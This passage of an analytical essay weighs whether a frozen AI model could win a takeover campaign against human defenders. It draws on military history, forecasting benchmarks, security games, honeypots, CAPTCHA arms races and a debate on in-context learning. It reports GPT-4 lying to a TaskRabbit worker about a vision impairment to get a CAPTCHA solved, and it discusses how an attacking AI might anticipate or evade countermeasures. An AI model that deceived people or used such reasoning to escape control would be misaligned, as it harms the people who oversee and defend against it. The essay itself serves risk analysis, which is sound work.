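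Barak and Edelman also cite intelligence tests from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They argue that if raw intelligence were the key to leading organisations, executives would come from the very top of the range. But executives' scores rose with company size, from 0.4 at the smallest companies to 0.6 at medium-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest, so intelligence may still matter. An AI might also avoid the forecasting problem by gathering money, computers and allies, which are useful in almost any future.

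Barak and Edelman's argument is much weaker against a quick strike than against a long campaign. They expect AI to be far better than people at short tasks with clear results, including hacking and engineering, and an attack that was over in a day would draw mainly on such skills. Like Buterin, they expect people to have powerful AI tools of their own. People could use these tools, for example, to prove mathematically that important software has no exploitable flaws, but they would have to finish the proofs before the attack.

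### The first real attempt

An attacker that relies on surprise can't fully rehearse, because only the attack itself tests the whole plan. All the successful attackers practised parts of their plans. Israeli pilots bombed copies of Egyptian airfields in the desert. Japanese pilots learned to drop torpedoes in a shallow bay that resembled Pearl Harbor. Egypt practised crossing the canal under cover of regular exercises, and most of its soldiers learned that they were going to war only on the day of the attack. Russia kept its plan from many of its own troops until hours before the invasion, and some units set out without enough food, fuel or information about their destination.

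Simulation can also work surprisingly well. The German general Heinz Guderian wrote in his memoirs that he had little time to prepare orders for crossing the Meuse in 1940, so his staff reused the orders from a war game they had played that winter and changed the dates and times. A frozen model could do the same with a plan made in advance. But Guderian had also fought in Poland the year before, and the French defended the river much as the war game had assumed.

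Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that humanity has to get a dangerously capable AI right on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. He also argues that an AI built to prevent dangerous systems by destroying the world's AI chips would not get a thousand failed attempts, since people would notice. The same is true of an AI attempting a takeover. Yudkowsky would answer that a sufficiently capable AI could apply what it had learned in safe settings to the real attack. That is possible, but a frozen model whose attack failed would face warned defenders and have only the plans it already had or could work out from its notes.

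People sometimes succeed at very difficult things on the first try. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* cites the moon landing and attributes such successes to practice in similar situations with lower stakes. NASA flew four crewed Apollo missions before the landing, the last of which descended to about 15 kilometres above the surface. NASA could rehearse openly because it had no opponent who would respond by preparing a defence.

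Each small secret trial adds to the risk of being detected. To be 95 percent confident that a step works at least 99 percent of the time, an attacker with no other information needs 299 successes in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. If each trial also has a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance of completing all 299 unnoticed is also about 5 percent. If each trial has only a 0.1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance of completing them all unnoticed is about 74 percent. So an attacker can test its hacking tools many times on its own machines, but it can't run hundreds of trials to learn how a government reacts to an attempted coup.

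*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, argues that intelligence reduces the need for such trials. A clever enough AI could find the answer in data it already had, run many quick tests at once, or design something that works whichever of its guesses is right. Engineers took the last approach with the first GPS satellites, giving them two clock settings, one that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't. These arguments are strongest for physics and engineering, where the thing being tested doesn't react to the tester, whereas human defenders can choose a response that the attacker didn't guess.

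Reed (2026) is far more sceptical about simulation. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that for most tasks the data an AI would need does not exist until it deals with real people, whose preferences no simulator captures. He compares an AI just out of the data centre to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within about five minutes his plan has almost nothing to do with the game. An AI that tested its plan only on simulated people could also be wrong about real people in the same way every time, much as the American navy's depth recorder gave the same wrong depth as its faulty torpedoes.

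However, Reed expects companies to use AI throughout the economy, which would give it some of the missing practice. An AI that tests networks for weaknesses, negotiates contracts or advises officials can learn how people respond without doing anything suspicious. A frozen model could use that experience only through its notes or training before its release. Ordinary work would also teach an AI much more about breaking into systems and persuading people than about holding on to power when people try to take it back.

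## Can broad training let a frozen model foresee countermeasures?

A frozen model can't rehearse a takeover against real defenders, but it has been trained on accounts of many earlier conflicts. Its training text includes military histories, engineering manuals, reports on computer break-ins and the guides that security teams follow after an attack. It has therefore already learned most of the countermeasures people have written about. If it could plan for all of them before it started, it might have nothing to learn during the campaign. The worm that deleted its victims' files when they cancelled their stolen keys is a small-scale example, because its author had predicted that standard response.

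### Knowing is not the same as predicting

To plan for a countermeasure, an attacker has to know that it exists, expect defenders to use it, and have a way to defeat it. An attacker can meet some of these conditions and not others. In the Second World War, British scientists found that bombers could hide from radar by dropping strips of metal foil, which filled the screens with false echoes. Britain held the strips back for more than a year, fearing that Germany would copy them. German engineers had already discovered the same effect, but their leaders stopped work on it for fear of giving Britain the idea. When the bombers first dropped the strips, over Hamburg in July 1943, Germany had no remedy ready, and Britain lost only 12 of about 790 aircraft.

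An attacker doesn't need to predict when defenders will use a countermeasure if it prepares for that countermeasure from the start, as ransomware gangs do when they destroy backups. But the literature describes far more countermeasures than any one group of defenders will use, and preparing for all of them takes time and money and gives defenders more to notice.

AI models show a similar gap between knowledge and prediction in science. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the approach that had worked from four options in 79 percent of cases. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance.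 When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the researchers had done.

GPT-5.4 also dated the advances too late, by a median of six and a half months. This is partly because the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so any forecaster who allowed for later dates would look slow. Given the same background material, people scored 73 percent on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 52.5 percent for the older GPT-4o. But the people answered after the events and may have remembered some, despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

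### Forecasting from memory and with the news

Results on tests of forecasting world events depend on whether the model can look things up. Most of these tests use the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 questions from a betting site, without search or background information. The result for Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest, because some of the other models' training data overlapped with the later questions. On questions settled after its training data ended, its error score was 0.183. Assigning every question the overall share of "yes" outcomes as its probability would have scored 0.216, so the model's knowledge reduced the error by about 15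 percent. The two newer Claude models did no better than the ones they replaced.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. It tests its own basic models with and without the current betting price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that without the price they score 51.5 on the market questions, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50. With the price they score 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it.

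Systems that can read the news do far better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems were statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The best system writes its own search queries, collects recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the Institute had already acknowledged the same weakness.

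A contest with live human opponents largely answers that objection. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That margin is far too small to show that either side was better, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer 2026 contest.

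A frozen model that can read current news doesn't have to predict from memory alone, and it may forecast many public events about as well as the best human forecasters. But defenders who suspect that an attacker expects a certain move can choose another, whereas a central bank doesn't change its interest rate decision because a model predicted it.

### How knowledge ages

A model's picture of the world also gets older during a campaign. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year's web text and tested it on every other year. If L(s, t) is the prediction error of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, the cost of being out of date is

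ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This drop in performance grew smoothly as the years got further apart, and it grew faster when a model had to predict later text rather than earlier text.

The effect on useful work is less consistent. The same team found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations in more recent scientific papers but better at answering questions about more recent news. The news articles all dated from 2020 or earlier, so the improvement doesn't show how the models handle events after their training. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested such events and found that several older models became much less accurate on questions about news from the months after their training data ended. Most struggled even when given an article containing the answer. Li and colleagues saw no such drop on their betting questions, perhaps because those depend less on knowing recent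 facts.

The loss is easier to see over longer periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained only on text from before 1931, and measures how surprising later events in the *New York Times* are to the model. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the surprise climbs sharply after 1930, peaks for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. A two-year campaign would cover only the beginning of a curve like that, but two years is a long time in computer security, and the attacker would have to look up most of the software flaws that mattered by the end of the campaign.

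### Predicting an opponent

Wargames test prediction against an opponent who has a reason to mislead. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne placed the actions on a scale where the first use of nuclear weapons was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

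In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were off by an average of 85 points and GPT-5.2's by 97. The models detected and exploited each other's habits. Claude, for example, detected that GPT-5.2 tended to hold back, and won every game between them.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved differently, and the same predictions became dangerous. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack, which escalated to all-out war through a random accident built into the simulation. Gemini 3 Flash had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of making threats it didn't carry out. In another game, Gemini noted that such a record might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent without a deadline to 33 percent with one.

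The sample is small, and all the opponents were AI models. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations and found that the models' choices resembled people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about how to outwit an enemy. The study didn't measure how well the models would predict people, but a model that assumed people would act as it does would predict them less accurately as a campaign went on.

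### Seventeen countermeasures

In the imaginary two-year campaign described earlier, defenders had time for 17 rounds of countermeasures. Suppose the attacker is ready for each round with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it is ready for all 17 is p¹⁷, which is about 17 percent if p = 0.9 and about 84 percent if p = 0.99.

Being ready for a countermeasure includes every step that the German defences failed to complete. If a model knows 99 percent of the countermeasures it will meet, expects 80 percent of those in time and can defeat 90 percent of the ones it expects, p is only about 0.71 (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9).

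An attacker doesn't necessarily lose the first time something surprises it. Suppose it has a fallback plan that works with probability r. It then survives each round with probability p + (1 − p)r. Alternatively, it may have enough money, computers or allies to absorb two surprises and lose only on the third:

| Ready for each countermeasure | No surprises in 17 rounds | Survives if fallbacks work half the time | Survives if it can absorb two surprises |
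|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2% | 6% | 8% |
| 90% | 17% | 42% | 76% |
| 99% | 84% | 92% | 99.9% |

Fallback plans help most in the middle row, where surprises are likely but few. Surprises are less likely over fewer rounds. If slower defenders complete only four, an attacker with p = 0.9 faces no surprises 66 percent of the time.

The independence assumption is doubtful. A model might understand its opponents and foresee nearly everything, or misunderstand them and be wrong repeatedly. In an extreme case, it has a 90 percent chance of foreseeing all 17 countermeasures and otherwise foresees none. Its chance of foreseeing any single countermeasure is still 90 percent, but its chance of foreseeing all of them rises from 17 percent to 90 percent. The ability to absorb two surprises then doesn't help, because the model faces either no surprises or 17.

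An attacker can also fail through its own mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with more and more steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell roughly as pⁿ, where n is the number of steps and p is a fixed chance of getting each step right. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain number of steps and then failed abruptly.

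### Making a defence hard to predict

Defenders can reduce p on purpose. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program built by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to decide when to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. ARMOR chose at random, but gave more protection to the places where an attack would do the most harm.

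The method comes from security games, in which a defender commits to a set of probabilities and an attacker studies them before choosing a target. Suppose there are two terminals and one dog team. An attack on the larger terminal is worth 4 to the attacker and an attack on the smaller one 2, but an attack where the dogs are is worth nothing. If the dogs are at the larger terminal with probability c, the attacker expects to gain 4(1 − c) there and 2c at the smaller one. The defender does best by making these equal:

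4(1 − c) = 2c, so c = 2/3

The attacker then gains 4/3 on average, whichever terminal it chooses. If the dogs were always at the larger terminal, the attacker would gain 2 at the smaller one. If the dogs switched terminals on a fixed schedule, the attacker could wait until they were at the smaller one and gain 4 at the larger.

A model that had read every paper on security games and knew the exact probabilities still couldn't do better than 4/3 without knowing where the dogs were that day. It might find out by watching the terminals or by breaking into the computer that stores the schedule, which an AI might do more easily than most attackers. Defenders also need several useful options, because they can't keep an attacker guessing if a single software patch is the only remedy. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether ARMOR prevented any.

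Decoys work similarly. A honeypot is a fake server that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any contact with it raises an alarm. If a tenth of the machines on a large network are honeypots and an intruder can't tell them apart, it has only about a 12 percent chance of entering 20 machines without touching a honeypot (0.9²⁰). A model will have read about honeypots, but it won't know from that which machines are fake.

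Defenders could also publish false reports to mislead a model that follows the news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles improved models' forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. But false reports would mislead other defenders too. Secrecy also hinders defenders, because Britain could keep its foil strips secret only by not using them, and a countermeasure that few people know about can't protect many people.

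### Defenders who repeat themselves

Most defenders don't choose at random, and they learn from many of the same books the model was trained on. Health workers ended the SARS outbreak with isolation and quarantine, which are old methods, and the fibre-optic drones in Ukraine revived an old way of steering missiles. Security teams publish their procedures for others to follow. People are also bad at being unpredictable without help. When psychologists ask them to make up a random series of coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often. Defenders who ask an AI model for new ideas may still be predictable, since an attacker trained on much the same text could produce the same list.

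So a well-read model could probably predict much of what defenders would do, especially in the first few rounds, when they would turn to familiar methods. But people often repeat a countermeasure because it works even on an opponent who expects it. Russia could easily have guessed that Ukraine would build faster interceptors against its jet-powered drones, but Ukraine still stopped most of the drones. An AI would know from the start that people might cut the power to its data centres, but it would still need another supply of electricity.

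## Does each new CAPTCHA force attackers to retrain?

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to admit people and keep programs out, such as typing a warped word or clicking every picture of a bus. The idea dates from 1997, when Andrei Broder and his colleagues built one to stop programs from submitting pages to the AltaVista search engine. Websites have changed their tests many times since, and researchers have published success rates after most of the changes. These rates can show whether each new test stopped the existing programs until somebody trained a new one.

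A CAPTCHA can fail even if programs rarely pass it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the idea as economic: the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software. But a failed attempt costs a program almost nothing. If it passes each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A program that passes a CAPTCHA 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of getting in within 20 attempts, so Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, wanted programs to pass less than 0.01 percent of the time and people more than 80 percent.

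### Distorted text

Yahoo used a test called EZ-Gimpy, which showed a warped English word on a cluttered background. In September 2002 the computer scientists Mori and Malik wrote a program that could read it, according to *Up to the Challenge*, an article in SIAM News. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) reports a success rate of 92 percent on EZ-Gimpy and 33 percent on a harder version that required three words. Although they had written the program for these tests, they note on their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that its methods came from general research on recognising objects.

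Yahoo kept EZ-Gimpy for almost two more years. During that time, Moy et al. raised the success rate of attacks on it to 99 percent in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*. In August 2004, Yahoo replaced it with a CAPTCHA that used random letters and digits crossed by lines and arcs. Within months, Chellapilla and Simard had a program that read the new one 45.7 percent of the time.

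They attacked six text tests in all, with success rates from 4.9 to 66.2 percent. For each one, they wrote code to find the characters and trained a neural network on 1,600 hand-labelled examples to recognise them. If the code finds all the characters with probability s, and the network recognises each with probability r, the program reads all n characters correctly with probability s × rⁿ. For Yahoo's new test, this was 0.584 × 0.952⁵, or 0.457. Google's letters often touched, so the code found them all only 10 percent of the time.

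Chellapilla and Simard therefore recommended tests in which the letters are hard to separate. They thought an attacker would need extensive work to adjust even to a change of fonts or arcs. This was reasonable for the programs of the time, though their own attack on Yahoo's replacement test was nearly the same as their attack on Ticketmaster's.

Designers could not keep adding distortion, because people had to read the letters too. *Building segmentation based human friendly human interaction proofs* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) already described an arms race in which the tests were getting harder for genuine users. In 2014 Google reported that a type of network it had developed to read house numbers could read Google's own hardest distorted text with 99.8 percent accuracy after being trained on it. In a 2023 study of 1,400 people by Andrew Searles and colleagues, participants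 read distorted text correctly only 50 to 84 percent of the time.

### Grids of pictures

In December 2014 Google began replacing distorted text with a new version of its reCAPTCHA service. The visitor ticks a box and may then have to select, for example, every picture that contains a fire hydrant. Software also scores the visitor's browser, cookies and history, and visitors with a good enough score see no pictures. A later version usually works entirely in the background and gives the website a score between 0 and 1.

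In 2016, less than two years after the picture grids were introduced, researchers passed them 71 percent of the time using existing image-labelling services. By 2024 another team had trained a program on about 14,000 labelled pictures of 13 kinds of object, and it passed every session. Searles and colleagues found that people solved the grids 81 percent of the time, which they compared with 85 percent for a specialised program.

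*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that the 2024 program recognised none of the boats, taxis and tractors it was shown, which it had not been trained on. A general model that takes both pictures and text recognised 82 percent of the taxis and all of the boats and tractors, though the test used only 59 pictures in total. Google could have stopped the 2024 program, but not the general model, by showing more tractors.

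Even fairly old general models can now pass the grids. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used CLIP and OWLv2, two types of model from 2021 and 2023 that match pictures with words. They didn't train the models further, but used 1,000 labelled puzzles to choose the settings. The models got only 58 percent of one kind of puzzle and 43.5 percent of another exactly right, yet they passed 92.6 percent of 500 live sessions, because Google accepts some imperfect answers and lets visitors try again. However, OWLv2 failed all 24 puzzles about pedestrian crossings, a weakness Google could exploit.

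CLIP and OWLv2 are good evidence that an attacker no longer needs to train a program for a particular test. They are weaker evidence that a frozen model can handle a new defence, because picture-grid CAPTCHAs are older than both models.

### Puzzles designed to stop general models

General models began to pass many existing CAPTCHAs in 2025. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60 percent of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles expired. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 kinds of CAPTCHA and found that they reliably recognised objects but had more trouble clicking on an exact spot, reasoning about space in several steps, and tracking something across frames.

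Designers then built puzzles around these weaknesses. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that leading models passed older logic puzzles 80 to 100 percent of the time, so they invented 27 new kinds. In some, the visitor must count holes, work out how a box folds, or see a shape that appears only when it moves. People solved 98.8 percent of the puzzles, while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 percent.

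That gap is partly due to how the team chose the puzzles. They kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed it less than 30 percent of the time and people passed it more than 90 percent of the time. But the other companies' models failed too, so the weaknesses were not unique to Gemini. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 attempted only 135 puzzles, at $6.02 each. At that price, each success cost about $100, while a person could solve a puzzle in half a minute.

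By September 2026 the new puzzles were less secure. On 15 of the 27 kinds, *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 20.4 percent for the best general model and 47.6 percent for a much smaller model trained partly on CAPTCHAs. General models had improved in seven months but had not closed the gap, and special training still made a large difference.

General models had much less trouble with the newest test, published on 20 November 2026. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 kinds of puzzle about space and movement, such as getting a sofa around a corner. People solved 94.1 percent, GPT-6 Astra 74.1 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra did worst on puzzles that unfold over several frames, solving 52 percent. The test had already failed as a barrier to programs when it was published, because a model that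 passes about three times in four seldom needs a second attempt.

Training on older CAPTCHAs was almost useless for the new puzzles. An open model called ReCAP-32B had learned to solve 84.2 percent of the kinds covered by *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), more than twice its rate before the training. On Ding and colleagues' puzzles it solved 1.6 percent. When they trained a small model on 55,000 solved examples of their own puzzles, it went from 1.6 to 33.1 percent, still less than half of what GPT-6 Astra managed without such practice. (OpenAI may have included similar puzzles in its training, so "without such practice" means only that Ding and colleagues gave it none.)

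Strong models also still fail some easy tests. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. The model had to find the one shape that didn't match the others, but it kept reconsidering its answer until the puzzle expired.

### One frozen model or a series of new ones?

The main results are these:

| Test and when it appeared | Solver | Trained for this test? | Success rate |
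|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's second text test, August 2004 | Purpose-built program, within months | Yes | 46% |
| Picture grids, December 2014 | Image-labelling services, 2016 | No | 71% |
| Picture grids, December 2014 | Specialised program, 2024 | Yes | 100% of sessions |
| Picture grids, December 2014 | CLIP and OWLv2, 2026 | No, apart from settings | 93% of sessions |
| 27 new kinds, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, February 2026 | No | 6% |
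| 15 of those kinds | Small model, September 2026 | Yes, on CAPTCHAs | 48% |
| 125 new kinds, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | No | 74% |

Attackers need less training for each test than they did in 2004. But the solvers in the table are different models, and most of the later ones are newer. If GPT-5.2 fails a test and GPT-6 Astra passes it, OpenAI overcame the defence by training another model, and an attacker who had only GPT-5.2 would still fail. The two sets of new puzzles also differ, so GPT-6 Astra's 74 percent doesn't show how well it would do on the puzzles that stopped GPT-5.2.

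*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent of puzzles from ten fairly familiar kinds. In the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, the same model solved 2.8 percent of puzzles from 15 new kinds. Part of this difference comes from how the two teams ran their tests, because the model solved only 23.3 percent of an older set in the second test. Still, the new designs cut its success rate in that test from 23.3 to 2.8 percent.

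A frozen model can also improve if someone changes the software around it. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold that helps a model examine the picture and check its own work. With the same weights, three models gained 21 to 26 percentage points on a set of 20 kinds of puzzle, and the best reached 46.8 percent. People wrote that scaffold, but a model that can program might write some of it.

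Some failures that look like a lack of skill may need very little learning to fix. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from 11.4 to 70.5 percent by training it on 20 kinds of puzzle. Before training, it averaged 57 percent on the four kinds that submit the answer automatically and almost zero on the 16 where it had to press a button to submit. Its main problem was usually not submitting an answer, and a line of instructions might have fixed some of that. Three larger general models scored between 49 and 69 percent on the same puzzles without the training.

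Salman and Bicakci combined a frozen general model with a fast specialised program that kept training. The program classified most pictures, and the general model classified those on which the program had low confidence. The general model's answers then became training data for the program. After about two puzzles containing taxis, the program recognised 96 percent of taxis, although learning a new object made it somewhat worse at recognising the old ones.

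They then simulated a year in which the defender made small changes to the pictures every month to fool the specialised program. The first changes cut the program's accuracy from 83 percent to zero, but the general model's only from 79 to 75 percent. Retraining each month on the general model's answers brought the program back to between 60 and 64 percent on average. As in Go, the defender did better with a copy to practise on. A program whose training the defender could reproduce exactly averaged 28 percent before each month's retraining, compared with at least 53 percent for the others.

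In that simulation the general model never had to change. However, the defender aimed every attack at the specialised program and didn't know the general model was there, so the result doesn't show how well the general model would have performed against an attack designed for it.

So a broadly trained model often needs no retraining when a new test resembles older ones, such as a picture grid with a new object. But designers who look for tasks that current models can't do have still found some, and solving those puzzles has usually required a newer or specially trained model. In September, the best general model still failed the February 2026 puzzles four times out of five. An attacker with frozen weights and half a year to win might have faced these puzzles at the start and never solved them reliably.

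### Tests that don't depend on skill

Many websites now rely less on puzzles and more on evidence that a program can't produce through intelligence alone. Google gives higher scores to visitors with an established account and browsing history. Since 2022, websites have been able to skip the puzzle when an Apple device certifies its user. In October 2023, the social network X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines a dollar a year to post. A company now called World scans people's eyes and gives each person digital proof that they are a unique human.

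To pass these checks, a program needs a trusted device, money or a real person's identity, rather than better eyesight or reasoning. It may be able to buy or steal what it needs. Websites also need a way to let in genuine visitors without an established history, and they often use a puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb argue that this fallback has become the weakest part of the defence.

Attackers have long been able to pay people to solve new puzzles instead. In 2010, Marti Motoyama and colleagues found that services selling this work usually charged about a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs. Workers at one service even coped with an unfamiliar test in which they had to tell cats from dogs. By comparison, a 2025 system built on GPT-4o cost $24 per thousand attempts, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb paid an average of $150 to $268 per thousand to have Claude Sonnet 5 solve picture grids. An attacker who hired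 people didn't need a program that could learn, because the workers could read the new instructions.

An AI can hire people too. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, with a researcher carrying out some of the steps for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution. GPT-4 didn't learn any new visual skill, but it needed money and a worker who didn't know they were helping an AI.

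## Can a model adapt through its context and notes alone?

A frozen model might meet an unfamiliar defence in the middle of a campaign, much as current models meet new kinds of CAPTCHA. It could not wait for a newer model to replace it, so it would have to deal with the defence by reading about it, reasoning in writing and keeping notes. Steven Byrnes thinks a model working this way can only rearrange ideas it already understands. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks it could plausibly build up new ones.

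### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often proposes a thought experiment in which a language model has no linear algebra in its training data, either because all the text predates the subject or because everything related to it was removed. Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers) and the transformations they represent. The model then gets any number of linear algebra textbooks in its context window and faces tricky questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

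His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A student can't understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication before matrices, and nearly every sentence in the book connects one of these unfamiliar ideas to another. A person with the same books would be lost at first too, but after some weeks the same sentences would make sense to her because her brain had changed. Her notes would matter much less than that change. If she could send them back in time to herself before she started, she would still need weeks to learn the subject. Byrnes therefore expects the model would do no better with the private notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped develop the theory of matrices in the 19th century.

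Nobody has run exactly this experiment, but Levine and colleagues came fairly close with a small model trained on text from before 1931, which included no computer programs. When they gave it examples of Python programs, it could write only very simple programs and make small changes to the examples. That fits Byrnes's prediction, but a few examples are much less help than a textbook, and much larger models might do better.

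### The argument from layers

Byrnes supports his prediction with an argument about how language models are built. To choose each token, the model runs a forward pass, which sends the text through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the layers below it. Lower layers can't use what a higher layer works out, in that pass or later ones, unless the model writes it out as text.

If a network has L layers and needs c of them to work out each new concept from the concepts it depends on, it can build a chain of at most L/c new concepts in a single pass. With 100 layers and five per concept, the limit is 20. Adding textbooks to the context doesn't raise the limit, because the network processes different parts of a long text in parallel. Training helps because once a concept is in the weights, the lowest layers can recognise it immediately, leaving the remaining layers free for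 something else.

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of training, as researchers showed in 2022. But a program that learns a game from scratch may need millions of steps, each building on the last. He thinks a model with fixed weights can't practically imitate that many, and concludes that a model's real understanding has to be in its weights.

Mallen's main reply is that the model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. After each pass it writes a token, which the next pass can use. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore perform up to T × L layers of calculation in sequence, or a million if it has 100 layers and writes 10,000 tokens. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, depend on this. But everything a high layer has worked out must pass through the choice of a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice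 carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), far less than the thousands of numbers in each layer. Mallen agrees that this is a bottleneck but thinks models might cope with it.

He also compares the model's stored activations to weights. Activations are the numbers the network calculates as it processes a text, and the software keeps some of them for later passes to look up. These stored activations affect the next token much as a change in the weights would. If the model has written a good explanation of what a matrix is, the numbers stored at the end of it might summarize the whole idea in a form that later passes can use immediately.

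Another participant in the discussion pointed out that this is limited, because the third layer can look up only what the second layer computed from the earlier text. The richest results come from the highest layers, so they are available only to layers that are nearly as high. Mallen agreed, but he hopes that a well-chosen sentence could be simple enough for even the low layers to extract its meaning.

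Byrnes answers that an explanation in the model's notes is no different from another sentence in a textbook. On every pass, the model reads the books and its own notes "with fresh eyes" and has the same number of layers to make sense of them. The textbooks already contain the best explanations people have written. If none of them can teach the model eigenvectors in one pass, he sees no reason why its notes would.

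Textbooks are written for people, but Mallen suggests training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own low layers, for instance by using analogies with things it already knows. The model could also learn to notice when an explanation has failed and look for another. He admits this might be messy and very inefficient, but says the same of the way people developed linear algebra. He also agrees that current models would fail Byrnes's test, so the two disagree mainly about what future models could do.

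### How much would a model have to learn?

Mallen's last argument matters most for takeover. He doubts that an AI would need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, because the necessary fields already have well-developed concepts, which the model learned in training.

Byrnes agrees with much of this. He says his argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid, or even that they can't become superintelligent. They can combine familiar ideas in new ways, just as a person can picture a fuzzy pink microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits. He thinks someone who had read as much code as a language model has wouldn't need to learn anything new, in his sense of the word, to finish a programming job that takes most people eight hours.

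Byrnes thinks the difference between people and language models also depends on how much time they have. He imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a building. After one minute they would have learned very little, and future language models might match them. After 100 years they would have founded new sciences, which he thinks the models could not do. A two-year campaign falls in between, long enough for a person to master an existing field but seldom long enough for defenders to invent a new one and base a working defence on it. Most countermeasures in past conflicts were old methods or new combinations of them.

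People can also do deep work without holding all of it in mind at once. A programmer can use a library of code without knowing how it works inside, and a mathematician can use a theorem without remembering its proof. If a model divides a problem into small results that it can use by reading only their statements, it doesn't need to build a long chain of new concepts in any single pass. Byrnes's limit then applies to each step instead of to the whole project. Mathematics divides up neatly in this way, and AI has recently produced a great deal of it, but a defence against an AI might not.

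### The proofs of October and November 2026

In his reply to Mallen, Byrnes cited a general agreement among mathematicians that language models had not come up with useful new ways of thinking about problems. AI has since solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics.

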